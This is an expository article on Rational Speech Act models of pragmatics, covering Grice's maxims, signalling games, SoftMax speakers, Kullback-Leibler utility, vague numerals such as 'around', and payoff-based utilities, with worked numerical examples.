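# Rational Speech Act models with SoftMax speakers: Kullback-Leibler utility, approximate rationality and mixed strategies

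## Speakers, listeners and literal meaning: the model in outline

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework is a family of mathematical models of how people choose what to say and interpret what others say. It belongs to pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. In an RSA model, a speaker chooses a message by considering what a listener would believe on hearing it, and the listener infers what situation probably led the speaker to choose that message. The speaker uses better messages more often but does not always use the best one, and the listener ends up more or less confident of an interpretation. Researchers have applied the framework to hyperbole, metaphor, vague adjectives and polite speech. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke, 2021) extends it to sentences with "if".

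The stock example is the word "some". A person who hears "Alex ate some of the cookies" will usually conclude that Alex did not eat all of them. But on the standard view of its meaning, the sentence is still true if Alex ate them all, so the listener must infer "not all" from something other than the literal meaning.

### Grice's account of what listeners infer

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a source for it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that conversation is normally a cooperative effort, in which each participant expects the others to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. Grice calls this the Cooperative Principle and spells it out in maxims under four headings:

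- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so. (Grice had doubts about the second half.)
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners who assume that a speaker is following these maxims can infer more than the speaker's words literally mean. Grice called such an inference a conversational implicature. In one of his examples, A is planning a holiday in France, would like to visit a friend, and asks B where the friend lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than A needs, but B shows no sign of being unhelpful. A can infer that B does not know which town the friend lives in, since naming a town without knowing it was the right one would have violated Quality.

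The cookie case works in a similar way. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, lays out the usual reasoning. The speaker said "some" when "all" would have been relevant and more informative. A speaker who knew that "all" was true would have said it. This speaker knows how many cookies Alex ate, so "all" must be false. Degen objects that the traditional form of this argument is all-or-nothing, because the implicature arises if every premise holds and fails to arise otherwise. The argument cannot represent a listener who is three-quarters sure that some cookies are left, or a speaker who usually, but not always, prefers the stronger sentence.

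Grice wanted a deeper basis for the maxims than habit. One aim of his lectures was to see "talking as a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior", and he compared conversation with helping someone to mend a car. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. But Grice did not supply a measure of informativeness, or a rule for how a rational speaker acts on it. Both need a more exact description of the speaker and listener's situation.

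### Communication as a signalling game

Game theory has a description to offer. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how messages could come to communicate anything without having a meaning beforehand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* describes it, such a game has a sender who observes the state of the world and a receiver who does not. Here the sender is a speaker, the receiver is a listener, and the game has these parts:

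- a set of states *w*, the ways the world might be;
- a prior P(*w*), the probability of each state before anyone speaks, which both players know;
- a set of messages *m* that the speaker can choose from;
- a strategy for each player: the speaker's fixes a message for every state, and the listener's fixes an interpretation for every message;
- a payoff *U*, which depends on the state, the message and the interpretation, and which the two players share.

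The shared payoff is the formal counterpart of Grice's cooperation, since neither player can gain by misleading the other. A pair of strategies, S for the speaker and L for the listener, has an expected payoff, the average over states:

$$EU(S, L) = \sum_{w} P(w)\, U\big(w,\, S(w),\, L(S(w))\big)$$

In a simple example, the states "Alex ate some but not all" and "Alex ate all" are equally likely, and both players earn 1 if the listener identifies the state and 0 otherwise. If the speaker says "all" in the all-state and "some" in the other, and the listener reads "some" as "some but not all", the expected payoff is 1. If the speaker says "some" in both states, the expected payoff is 1/2, however the listener interprets the word.

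RSA models differ from Lewis's set-up in two ways. First, each message already has a literal meaning, which fixes the states in which it is true. English speakers, for example, already agree on what "all" means. Second, strategies are probabilistic. S(*m* | *w*) is the probability that the speaker sends message *m* in state *w*, and L(*w* | *m*) is the probability that the listener assigns to state *w* after hearing *m*.

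### The three levels of the basic model

The basic model has three imagined agents, each defined in terms of the one before. The equations here are for a speaker who knows the state.

At the bottom is the literal listener, L0, who takes a message to be true and draws no further conclusion. Let *t*(*m*, *w*) be 1 if message *m* is true in state *w* and 0 if it is false. Then

$$L_0(w \mid m) = \frac{t(m, w)\, P(w)}{\sum_{w'} t(m, w')\, P(w')}$$

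L0 rules out the states in which the message is false and rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they sum to 1. The model does not require such listeners to exist. Degen describes L0 as a dummy component included to tie the later reasoning to literal meaning.

The pragmatic speaker, S1, chooses a message by its effect on L0. Each message has a utility, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that L0 would give to the true state, less any cost C(*m*) of producing the message (for its length, say):

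$$U(m, w) = \ln L_0(w \mid m) - C(m)$$

S1 turns utilities into probabilities of use by the SoftMax rule:

$$S_1(m \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, U(m, w)\big)}{\sum_{m'} \exp\big(\alpha\, U(m', w)\big)}$$

The rationality parameter α sets how strongly differences in utility affect S1's choice of message. In the simplest case, where α = 1 and all messages have the same cost, S1 uses each message in proportion to the probability that L0 would give to the true state after hearing it.

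At the top is the pragmatic listener, L1, who hears a message and asks in which states S1 would have been likely to send it. L1 answers by Bayes' rule, weighting each state by its prior probability and by the probability that S1 would use the message there:

$$L_1(w \mid m) = \frac{S_1(m \mid w)\, P(w)}{\sum_{w'} S_1(m \mid w')\, P(w')}$$

Three of Grice's four headings are visible in the speaker's rule. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, show this by splitting the rule into factors. Suppose that L0 starts with equal probabilities for all states, and write |*m*| for the number of states in which *m* is true. Then

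$$S_1(m \mid w) \propto t(m, w) \times \left(\frac{1}{|m|}\right)^{\alpha} \times e^{-\alpha C(m)}$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is truth (Quality), the second favours messages that leave fewer states open (Quantity), and the third favours cheap messages (Manner). The truth factor carries no α. A false message leads L0 to give the true state probability 0, the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and the message drops out however small α is, so long as it is above 0. Scontras and colleagues see in this the special status that Grice gave to Quality: Grice had remarked that the other maxims perhaps come into play only once a speaker satisfies the first maxim of Quality. Relation has no factor of its own, although Degen finds something of its spirit in the informativeness term.

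### "Some" and "all" at α = 1

In the cookie example, suppose again that there are two states, now equally likely, and that the only messages are "some" and "all", neither of which has a cost. "Some" is true in both states, and "all" is true in only one. One pass through the model goes as follows.

"Some" rules out neither state, so the probability L0 assigns to each stays at 1/2. After "all", L0 assigns probability 1 to the all-state.

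In the all-state, S1 can truthfully say "all" or "some". The utility of "all" is ln(1) = 0, and that of "some" is ln(1/2), about −0.69. Exponentiating gives weights of 1 and 1/2, so S1 says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. In the other state, only "some" is true, so S1 always says it.

When L1 hears "some", it compares how likely S1 would be to say it in each state. S1 would say "some" with probability 1 if Alex had eaten some but not all of the cookies, and with probability 1/3 if Alex had eaten them all. The priors are equal, so the odds are three to one, and L1 gives "some but not all" probability 3/4.

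| | "some but not all" | "all" |
|---|---|---|
| L0's belief after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L0's belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| S1's probability of saying "some" in this state | 1 | 1/3 |
| S1's probability of saying "all" in this state | 0 | 2/3 |
| L1's belief after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| L1's belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |

The move from 1/2 to 3/4 is the closest the model comes to an implicature. An exact maximiser, a speaker who uses only messages of highest utility, would always say "all" in the all-state. A listener who expected this would be certain, on hearing "some", that cookies were left.

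The numbers depend on how finely the modeller divides the states. Schwarz, in *RSA models of scalar implicature*, uses three: all, some but not all, and none. Degen uses five equally likely states, one for each number of cookies Alex might have eaten from a plate of four. When L0 hears "some", four states remain possible, and the all-state has probability 1/4. In the all-state, S1 then says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2.

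In both versions, let *p* be the probability that L0 gives to the all-state after "some". At α = 1 and with no costs, S1 in the all-state says "some" with probability *p*/(1 + *p*). If both listeners have the same prior, Bayes' rule then gives L1 a probability of exactly *p*² for the all-state. Pragmatic reasoning therefore lowers the listener's probability for the all-state from 1/2 to 1/4 in the two-state version, from 1/4 to 1/16 with four cookies, and from 1/10 to 1/100 with ten. "Some" is a poorer description of an empty plate when the plate was large, so a speaker who uses it anyway gives stronger evidence that something is left. Degen points out that the traditional account, which considers only whether one sentence is stronger than another, predicts no such effect of the number of cookies, and that as far as Degen knew nobody had tested the prediction in detail.

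Prior beliefs enter the model in the same way. Suppose both listeners start out 90% sure that Alex, who loves cookies, will eat them all. Hearing "some" lowers L1's probability for the all-state from 0.9 to 0.81, so L1 still thinks Alex probably ate them all. (Modellers disagree about whether L0 should share the prior. If L0 starts from equal odds and only L1 starts at 90%, the result is 0.75.) In the traditional account, an implicature either arises or does not, so the account cannot describe a listener who finds "not all" more likely after hearing "some" but still doubts it.

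### Where the framework came from

The first RSA model dealt with how people use words to pick out objects. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, published in *Science*, Frank and Goodman (2012) showed participants sets of three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. Some participants bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and others bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third group was told that the speaker had used an unknown word, and their bets on the object measured the prior.

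The speaker chooses among the words that are true of the intended object, each with probability proportional to 1/|*m*|, where |*m*| is now the number of objects the word fits. Frank and Goodman derive this rule in the article's supplement from the logarithmic utility and the exponential choice rule, with constant cost and α = 1. Scontras and colleagues work through a case with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3, because "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two. This is the same split as in the cookie example. A listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square probability 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle".

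Anton Benz and Robert van Rooij had already proposed a similar architecture in 2007, as Scontras and colleagues acknowledge. Several game-theoretic accounts of the period also begin with a literal interpreter and have a speaker respond to it.

In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) applied the model to "some" and "all" and allowed the speaker to be unsure of the state. In one of their scenarios, Laura has received three letters, has looked at two of them, and reports that some of the letters have checks inside. She cannot know whether all three do, so the model predicts that the implicature from "some" to "not all" will weaken or disappear. To get this result, Goodman and Stuhlmüller give the speaker a private observation *o* and the beliefs P_o that result from it. The speaker values a message by its average utility over the states, weighted by P_o. Apart from cost,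 this ranks messages by how little the listener's resulting beliefs diverge from the speaker's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the speaker knows the state, this average utility, again apart from cost, reduces to the logarithm in S1's utility.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller also distinguish their 2013 model from game-theoretic accounts of language, which assume that speakers optimise fully, equivalent to letting α go to infinity. Those accounts also assume that speaker and listener reason about each other to great depth, whereas the 2013 model stops after one round.

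The speaker's probabilities therefore depend on two modelling choices: the utility, which sets how much better one message is than another, and the choice rule, which sets how often the speaker uses the better one. A modeller can change either without changing the other. In the cookie example, when the plate is empty, the utility of "some" is 0.69 lower than that of "all". With this utility, an exact maximiser would never say "some", whereas a SoftMax speaker with α = 1 would say "all" twice as often as "some".

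## Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of a message's worth

A speaker who knows the state can judge a message by the probability that the listener will assign to that state after hearing it. But many speakers are uncertain about the state. For example, someone asked how many people were at a crowded party may be sure that the number was between 40 and 100 and think 70 most likely. To rank this speaker's possible answers by usefulness, a model has to compare the listener's beliefs after each answer with the speaker's. RSA models do this with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published in 1951.

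### Surprisal and divergence

For someone with beliefs P, the surprisal of a state is −ln P(*w*). It is 0 for a state the person was certain of, and it rises without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, build the divergence out of surprisals. Speaker and listener start with the same prior. The observation *o* then brings the speaker to the beliefs P_o, and the message *m* brings the listener to the beliefs L_m. Suppose that both later learn the true state. The listener's surprisal will exceed the speaker's by ln P_o(*w*) − ln L_m(*w*). The speaker does not yet know which state is true, so the speaker averages this difference over the states, weighting each by P_o:

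$$D_{KL}(P_o \,\|\, L_m) = \sum_w P_o(w)\,\big[\ln P_o(w) - \ln L_m(w)\big]$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of beliefs are the same and positive otherwise. The KL utility of a message is minus this quantity, less any cost:

$$U(m, o) = -D_{KL}(P_o \,\|\, L_m) - C(m)$$

(Scontras and colleagues print the divergence with an extra minus sign in front, so what they call KL is already a utility, and larger is better.)

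Égré and colleagues illustrate the weighting with two states. The speaker gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the listener, after hearing the message, gives each 0.5. If the first state is true, the listener will be more surprised than the speaker by 0.59. If the second is true, the speaker will be more surprised by 1.61. With the speaker's weights, the average difference is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37. With the listener's weights, it would be about −0.51, as if the listener were better off for knowing less. Égré and colleagues use the speaker's weights because the speaker has seen more of the evidence.

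### The part that affects the choice

The utility splits into two sums and a cost:

$$U(m, o) = \sum_w P_o(w) \ln L_m(w) \;-\; \sum_w P_o(w)\ln P_o(w) \;-\; C(m)$$

The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the speaker's beliefs, which measures how unsure the speaker is. It does not contain *m*, so it adds the same constant K to the utility of every message. Adding K multiplies the numerator of the SoftMax rule, and every term of its denominator, by exp(αK), which cancels. An exact maximiser's choice does not change either. Apart from cost, then, the speaker's choice depends only on the first sum, the log probability that the speaker expects the listener to give to the truth.

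When the speaker knows the state, P_o puts probability 1 on it, the entropy is 0, and the utility before cost is ln L(*w* | *m*), as in the cookie example. This is why many RSA papers use KL utility without mentioning KL divergence.

The first sum is also used to judge forecasts. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave probability *q* to what happened scores ln *q*. The KL utility of a costless message is, up to a constant, the score the speaker expects the listener's beliefs to receive. The rule is "proper" because the divergence is 0 only when the two distributions match, so a speaker who could give the listener any beliefs would choose the speaker's own.

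Some natural-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the score were the probability the listener gives to the true state, without the logarithm. A speaker with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 would expect a listener with the same beliefs to score 0.82 and a listener certain of the first state to score 0.9, so the speaker would do best to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic rule, making the listener certain has an expected score of minus infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a related programme in epistemology, which tries to justify norms for a person's own beliefs by the epistemic utility of holding them. In an RSA model, the speaker assesses the listener's beliefs instead.

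### Reversing the arguments

KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping its arguments defines a different speaker. The reversed measure, D_KL(L_m ‖ P_o), is infinite whenever the listener gives some probability to a state the speaker has ruled out.

Suppose the speaker in the two-state cookie example knows that some but not all of the cookies are left. The reversed divergence is infinite for both "some" and the false message "all", because after either message L0 gives positive probability to the all-state, which the speaker has ruled out. A speaker guided by the reversed measure would therefore have no reason to prefer the true message. In the usual order, the divergence is 0.69 for "some" and infinite for "all". It stays finite when the listener is merely left with too many possibilities, which is the normal result of saying something true but incomplete.

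### Truthfulness as an infinite penalty

If a message is false in some state the speaker thinks possible, L0 gives that state probability 0 and P_o does not, so the message's utility is minus infinity. For any α above 0, the speaker never sends it, just as a speaker who knows the state never sends a false message. (At α = 0 the product α*U* is undefined. Grusdt and colleagues describe a speaker who chooses at random among true messages, which is the limit as α falls to 0.) Égré and Spector (2024) point out in *Explaining vague language* that a single measure thus covers two of Grice's maxims, Quality and Quantity.

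The penalty is severe, though. Consider a speaker who is 99% sure that Alex ate all the cookies. "All" would exclude a state to which the speaker gives probability 0.01, so its utility is minus infinity. "Some" has a utility of about −0.64. The speaker therefore says "some" every time, at any α above 0, and would do so even if 99.9999% sure. At full certainty, the probability of "all" jumps from 0 to 2/3 when α = 1, and to nearly 1 when α is large. Grice's maxim is milder because it requires adequate evidence, which a person who is 99% sure may well have.

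Two devices that modellers introduced for other purposes soften the penalty. The first is graded meanings, where *t*(*m*, *w*) can take any value from 0 to 1. Scontras and colleagues note that the RSA equations work just as well with such values, and van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland used them in 2021 to model typicality effects in words like "some" and "most". If "all" has the value 0.01 instead of 0 when some cookies are left, the expected log probability for the speaker who is 99% sure is −0.06 for "all" and −0.69 for "some". At α = 1 this speaker says "all" 65% of the time, close to the 2/3 of a speaker who is certain. But a speaker who knows that some cookies are left will now also falsely say "all" about 2% of the time, and this rate depends on α.

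The other device is to measure utility relative to a question. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, describe this as collapsing the listener's beliefs into coarser states that matter to the question. Suppose there were four cookies, all five possible numbers eaten are equally likely beforehand, and the question is whether Alex ate more than half. A speaker who is 99% sure that Alex ate four, and otherwise believes it was three, is certain of the answer. "All" leads L0 to the right answer with probability 1 and "some" with probability 1/2, so at α = 1 the speaker says "all" two times out of three. A speaker who knew that Alex ate exactly three would do the same, even though "all" would then be false. This suits a theory of hyperbole but is a problem for a theory of honest reporting. The device also doesn't help when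 the speaker is unsure of the answer to the question. If the listener wants to know whether any cookies are left, the utility of "all" is again minus infinity.

### "Around" and "between"

The partygoer can also avoid the infinite penalty by choosing a message that rules nothing out. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but doesn't convey that 70 is the most likely figure. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative, but it has a 20% chance of being false on the numbers Égré and colleagues assume. "Around 70" conveys where the likely values are, and it would not be plainly false if 85 people had come.

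"Around" is semantically vague because its truth conditions contain a parameter that context leaves open. Égré and colleagues analyze "*x* is around *n*" as meaning that *x* lies in the interval from *n* − *y* to *n* + *y*, where nothing fixes the radius *y*. "Between" has exact boundaries. One sign of the difference is that English speakers accept "between exactly 60 and exactly 80 people" but find "around exactly 70 people" odd.

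A listener can learn from "around *n*" without knowing *y*. The sentence is true of a number *k* if *y* is at least as large as the distance from *k* to *n*, and more of the possible radii reach a near number than a far one. If the listener's beliefs about *y* are independent of those about *x*, Bayes' rule gives

$$L_0(k \mid \text{around } n) \propto P(k) \times P\big(y \ge |n-k|\big)$$

With equal prior probabilities for every number from 0 to 2*n* and every radius from 0 to *n*, this becomes (*n* − |*n* − *k*| + 1)/(*n* + 1)², which peaks at *n* and falls evenly on both sides. With unequal priors the peak may lie elsewhere, but "around *n*" still raises the odds of a number nearer to *n* against a farther one whenever the listener thinks it possible that the radius *y* includes the nearer number but not the farther one. "Between" doesn't change the odds among the numbers in its interval.

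Égré and colleagues then construct a case in which "around" is the better message. The quantity runs from 0 to 8, with all nine values equally likely beforehand. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 8 and is fairly confident of 4.

| Value | Speaker's beliefs | L0 after "between 1 and 7" | L0 after "around 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 5, each | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 6, each | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
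| 1 and 7, each | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 8, each | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The divergence from the speaker's beliefs is 0.89 after "between 1 and 7" and 0.65 after "around 4". Most of the gap comes from the value 4, to which the listener gives probability 0.20 after "around" and 0.14 after "between". The listener who hears "around" also gives some probability to 0 and 8, which the speaker rules out, but this raises the divergence only by leaving less probability for the other values. No other "between" message has a lower divergence than "between 1 and 7". As Égré and Spector point out, a narrower interval would exclude a value that the speaker thinks possible, which would make the divergence infinite. The widest interval, "between 0 and 8", has a divergence of 1.14.

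With the same numbers, the reversed measure would be infinite for "around 4", because the listener still considers 0 and 8 possible, which the speaker has ruled out. It would be 1.27 for "between 1 and 7". The best message would be "between 3 and 5", with a divergence of 0.27, even though the speaker thinks this message has a 4% chance of being false.

The result depends on the infinite penalty. Suppose that listeners hear "between 3 and 5" a little loosely, so that its meaning has the value 0.01 instead of 0 outside the interval. In the usual order, its divergence then falls from infinity to 0.25, well below the 0.65 of "around 4". Égré and colleagues grant that people may use "between" with some slack, but hold that the slack is not part of its meaning. Their example proves that a vague message can beat every precise interval when the intervals are strict, but not that "around" would keep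 its advantage among speakers who take small risks with the truth. The comparison also leaves out sentences such as "I'm 80% sure it was between 60 and 80". Égré and Spector regard these as cumbersome and say that a full account would include them with an utterance cost.

Two facts about usage fit the analysis less well. A teacher who knows that 19 children came to class can say "around 20", although "exactly 19" would leave the listener with no doubt. Égré and colleagues connect such uses with round numbers, since "around 18 children" would be strange from the same teacher. They suggest that round numbers might have a lower cost. Also, when Ferson and colleagues asked people in 2015 for the widest interval compatible with an "around" sentence, the answers were much narrower than 0 to 2*n*. Égré and colleagues reply that people may leave out values that have become very improbable.

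### When the shape of the speaker's beliefs matters

Among precise messages, the speaker's confidence in 4 makes no difference. To see why, take a precise message that is true in every state the speaker thinks possible. In each of those states L0's belief is P(*w*)/P(*m*), where P(*m*) is the prior probability that the message is true. Put this into the divergence, and the utility before cost is

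$$U(m, o) = -D_{KL}(P_o \,\|\, P) - \ln P(m)$$

The first term measures how far the speaker's beliefs have moved from the prior, and it is the same for every message. The second is the surprisal of the message's being true. With equal costs, the best precise message is therefore the one that was least likely to be true beforehand, among those the speaker is sure of. The only feature of the speaker's beliefs that affects the choice is their support, the set of states to which they give some probability. Someone who thought all the values from 1 to 7 equally likely would rank the "between" messages exactly as the speaker in the table does. (If the listener's prior differs from the speaker's, the listener's is the one to use in both terms.)

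"Around" escapes this result because the listener's uncertainty about *y* works like a graded meaning, with *t*(*m*, *w*) equal to the probability that the interval reaches *w*. With graded meanings the formula gains a third term:

$$U(m, o) = -D_{KL}(P_o \,\|\, P) + \sum_w P_o(w) \ln t(m, w) - \ln \sum_w P(w)\,t(m, w)$$

The middle term is 0 for a precise message that is certainly true. For "around 4", it gets closer to 0 as the speaker's beliefs concentrate near 4, so the shape of those beliefs now matters. If the speaker finds the values from 1 to 7 equally likely, "between 1 and 7" has a divergence of 0 and "around 4" has a divergence of 0.14, so the preference reverses in favor of "between 1 and 7".

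### Learning the state and learning what the speaker saw

So far the speaker has cared only about the listener's beliefs about the state. Many RSA models use a more demanding utility. In Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, the listener has joint beliefs about the state and the speaker's observation, and the speaker tries to leave as little as possible uncommunicated about either:

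$$U_{joint}(m, o) = \sum_w P_o(w) \ln L(w, o \mid m) - C(m)$$

Since L(*w*, *o* | *m*) equals L(*w* | *m*) × L(*o* | *w*, *m*), this utility is the earlier one, which Égré and colleagues use, plus an extra term:

$$\sum_w P_o(w) \ln L(o \mid w, m)$$

The extra term is larger the better the listener can tell what the speaker observed. (Égré and colleagues' version is "marginal" because it first adds up the listener's joint beliefs over all the observations the speaker might have made.)

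With a literal listener, the two utilities lead to the same choices. Literal meaning depends only on the state, so L0's belief about the observation, given the state, is the same after every true message, and the extra term cancels. The two utilities therefore give the same predictions in a model with only one round of reasoning, like Goodman and Stuhlmüller's.

The marginal and joint utilities diverge in the second round, as an example from Bergen and colleagues shows. A class has taken a test, and it is equally likely that all the students passed or that only some did. In either case, there is an even chance that the speaker has seen the results. At α = 1, a first-level speaker who saw that everyone passed says "all" with probability 2/3 under both utilities. A speaker who has not seen the results can only say "some". When L1 hears "some", it therefore gives probability 0.4 to everyone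 having passed, but only 0.1 to everyone having passed and the speaker having seen it. A second-level speaker who saw that everyone passed says "all" 71% of the time with the marginal utility and 91% with the joint one.

The choice has larger consequences in lexical-uncertainty models, which Bergen and colleagues introduced. In these models, the literal listener and the first speaker take an interpretation of every word as given, such as a fixed radius for "around". Only L1 reasons about which interpretation is in use. Égré and colleagues expected such a model to reproduce their results about "around". They instead proved that, with the joint utility, the speaker's behaviour at every level of reasoning depends only on the support of the speaker's beliefs.

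The proof starts with two observations, *o*₁ and *o*₂, that leave the same states possible. Under a fixed interpretation *i*, every message is precise. If it is false in one of those states, its utility is minus infinity after both observations. If it is true in all of them,

$$U_1(m \mid o, i) = \sum_w P_o(w)\ln P(w, o) - \ln P_i(m) - C(m)$$

where P_i(*m*) is the prior probability that *m* is true under *i*. Only the first term depends on the observation, and it does not contain *m*. The utilities after *o*₂ are therefore those after *o*₁ plus a constant, and since SoftMax ignores constants, the first speaker behaves identically after both.

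The first pragmatic listener then has the beliefs

$$L_1(w, o \mid m) = \frac{P(w, o)\,\sum_i P(i)\,S_1(m \mid o, i)}{a(m)}$$

where *a*(*m*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the logarithm, the product becomes a sum of three terms: ln P(*w*, *o*), which does not contain *m*; the logarithm of the sum over interpretations, which is the same for *o*₁ and *o*₂ by the first step; and −ln *a*(*m*), which is the same for every observation. Once again the utilities after the two observations differ by a constant, so the second speaker cannot distinguish them. The same argument carries the result from each level to the next.

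In such a model, a speaker who is nearly sure the value is 4 says "around 4" as often as a speaker who considers each value from 1 to 7 equally likely. The listener L1 still favours central values somewhat after hearing the message, but this preference tends to fade with further rounds in the simulations of Égré and colleagues.

The theorem needs both the joint utility and the delay in reasoning about interpretations. With the marginal utility, the listener's belief about a state is a sum over observations, and the proof fails because the logarithm of a sum does not split up in the same way. Égré and colleagues report that a lexical-uncertainty model with the marginal utility can make predictions qualitatively like those of their own model, at least when α is very high. Their model, in which L0 already allows for every radius, also keeps its qualitative predictions with the joint utility.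 Changing the utility looks like the less disruptive repair, because Bergen and colleagues' explanations of sentences like "some or all", and of the special meanings people give to long-winded expressions, depend on leaving the interpretation open until L1.

### Payoffs and relevance as alternatives

KL utility takes no account of what the listener will do with the information. A pedestrian about to step into the road gains nothing from a remark about a passing cloud, however much it improves their beliefs about the sky. Sumers and colleagues give the listener a set of actions A and a payoff R(*a*, *w*) for each action in each state. The listener chooses actions by a SoftMax rule on expected payoff, π(*a* | *m*), and the speaker values a message by the payoff it will bring:

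$$U_{payoff}(m, w) = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid m)\, R(a, w)$$

They test this speaker in simulations of a game in which the listener picks one of three objects. An object's worth is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, which only the speaker knows, and the speaker can announce a value for one feature, truly or falsely. They compare the payoff speaker with a speaker who has KL utility, and with a third who selects the best object in advance and maximises the log probability that the listener will pick it. The results are averages over all 84 sets of three objects:

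| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Payoff in the current choice | Payoff over all possible choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs (KL utility) | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The best action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| The highest payoff | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The KL speaker picks true messages at random and may announce the value of blue when nothing blue is on offer. The payoff speaker more than doubles the listener's earnings, mostly by exaggerating. If circles are worth 1 and the best object is a circle, announcing that they are worth 2 makes the listener more likely to choose it. The listener then has a false belief, and earns slightly less than the KL speaker's listener when it uses the same message for other choices. Sumers and colleagues report that the qualitative results hold however closely the speakers approach exact maximisation,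 so the falsehoods come from the utility and not from noise in the choice rule. They also find that the payoff speaker becomes more truthful when it considers a wider range of choices the listener might face.

The simplest experiments cannot distinguish between these accounts, because all three speakers behave identically in a reference game, where one object is right and the others are worth nothing. The payoff utility becomes KL utility if the listener's "action" is to state a probability for each state and the payoff is the logarithmic score, because a listener who maximises exactly will then state their real beliefs. One can think of KL utility as suited to a listener whose decisions the speaker cannot foresee.

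Later work has moved towards combining the epistemic and payoff utilities. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues give the speaker both aims, and they attribute a long dispute over Grice's maxims of truthfulness and relevance to researchers' habit of modelling only one aim. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) applies the payoff utility to answers to "why?" questions, where the listener has to act in a causal situation that the speaker understands better.

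Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, also use KL divergence, but between different distributions. They work in relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication, in which an input is more relevant the more it improves a person's picture of the world and the less mental effort it takes. They measure an utterance's utility by the divergence between the audience's beliefs before and after it, without using the speaker's beliefs.

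In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee at 6 pm, and she replies that she does not want energizing drinks at this time of day. The probability that she does not want coffee rises from 0.40 to 0.92, and the probabilities for seven other drinks also change. Coffee contributes only 0.19 to the total of 2.35 over the eight propositions, while fruit tea contributes 1.46, because Peter becomes almost certain that Mary would accept it.

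The formula leaves out the speaker's beliefs, so it cannot distinguish informing from misleading. A false "all" changes a listener's beliefs as much as a true one. Relevance theory requires that the changes be improvements, but the formula does not include this requirement. The order of the arguments is also a problem. Unger and Buschmeier measure the divergence from the earlier beliefs to the later ones, so it is infinite whenever an utterance completely rules out something the audience had thought possible, as any plain, precise statement would. In KL utility, an infinite divergence instead indicates that the message might be false.

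If the arguments were reversed, the divergence of L0's new beliefs from the prior would be −ln P(*m*) for a precise message, the same term that ranks precise messages under KL utility. Cost aside, the two measures would then rank the precise messages that the speaker is sure are true in the same way, and differ only over those that might be false.

Unger and Buschmeier object that work on the standard RSA model has concentrated on utterances that convey a single proposition, whereas Mary's reply conveys several. KL utility can accommodate such replies, since a state can settle the truth of any number of propositions. They also argue that a model should not contain a literal listener, because comprehension has no stage at which anyone considers the literal meaning of a whole utterance. Dropping the literal listener would remove the starting point of every calculation above. So far, however,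 they model only how an audience chooses among interpretations and leave the speaker's choice of message to future work.

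## Exact optimality: speakers who always choose a best message

Most game-theoretic accounts of language assume that speakers are exact maximisers and that listeners count on it. (The SoftMax rule is a smooth version of this behaviour.)

### Lewis's signalling systems

In Lewis's original games, messages have no meaning before anyone uses them. Franke, in *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, describes the smallest interesting case, with two states, two messages and two actions. One action is right in the first state and the other in the second. Suppose the states are equally likely and both players earn 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. Each player has four pure strategies, so there are sixteen strategy pairs. In two of these pairs the listener always acts correctly, because the speaker uses a different message in each state and the listener responds to each message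 with the right action. Lewis called these pairs signalling systems, and suggested that a message in such a system means the state in which the speaker sends it.

Both signalling systems are Nash equilibria, since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In four of the other pairs, the speaker sends the same message in both states and the listener always takes the same action, which is right half the time. These pairs are also Nash equilibria, because changing the message has no effect on the listener's action, and the listener can learn nothing from a message that is always the same.

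One can set these four aside because both players would prefer a signalling system. But the two signalling systems differ only in which message goes with which state, so nothing in the game favours either. A community can settle on one by precedent, which is enough for an account of convention, Lewis's topic. A theory of implicature must also explain why listeners arrive at one particular interpretation of words they already understand.

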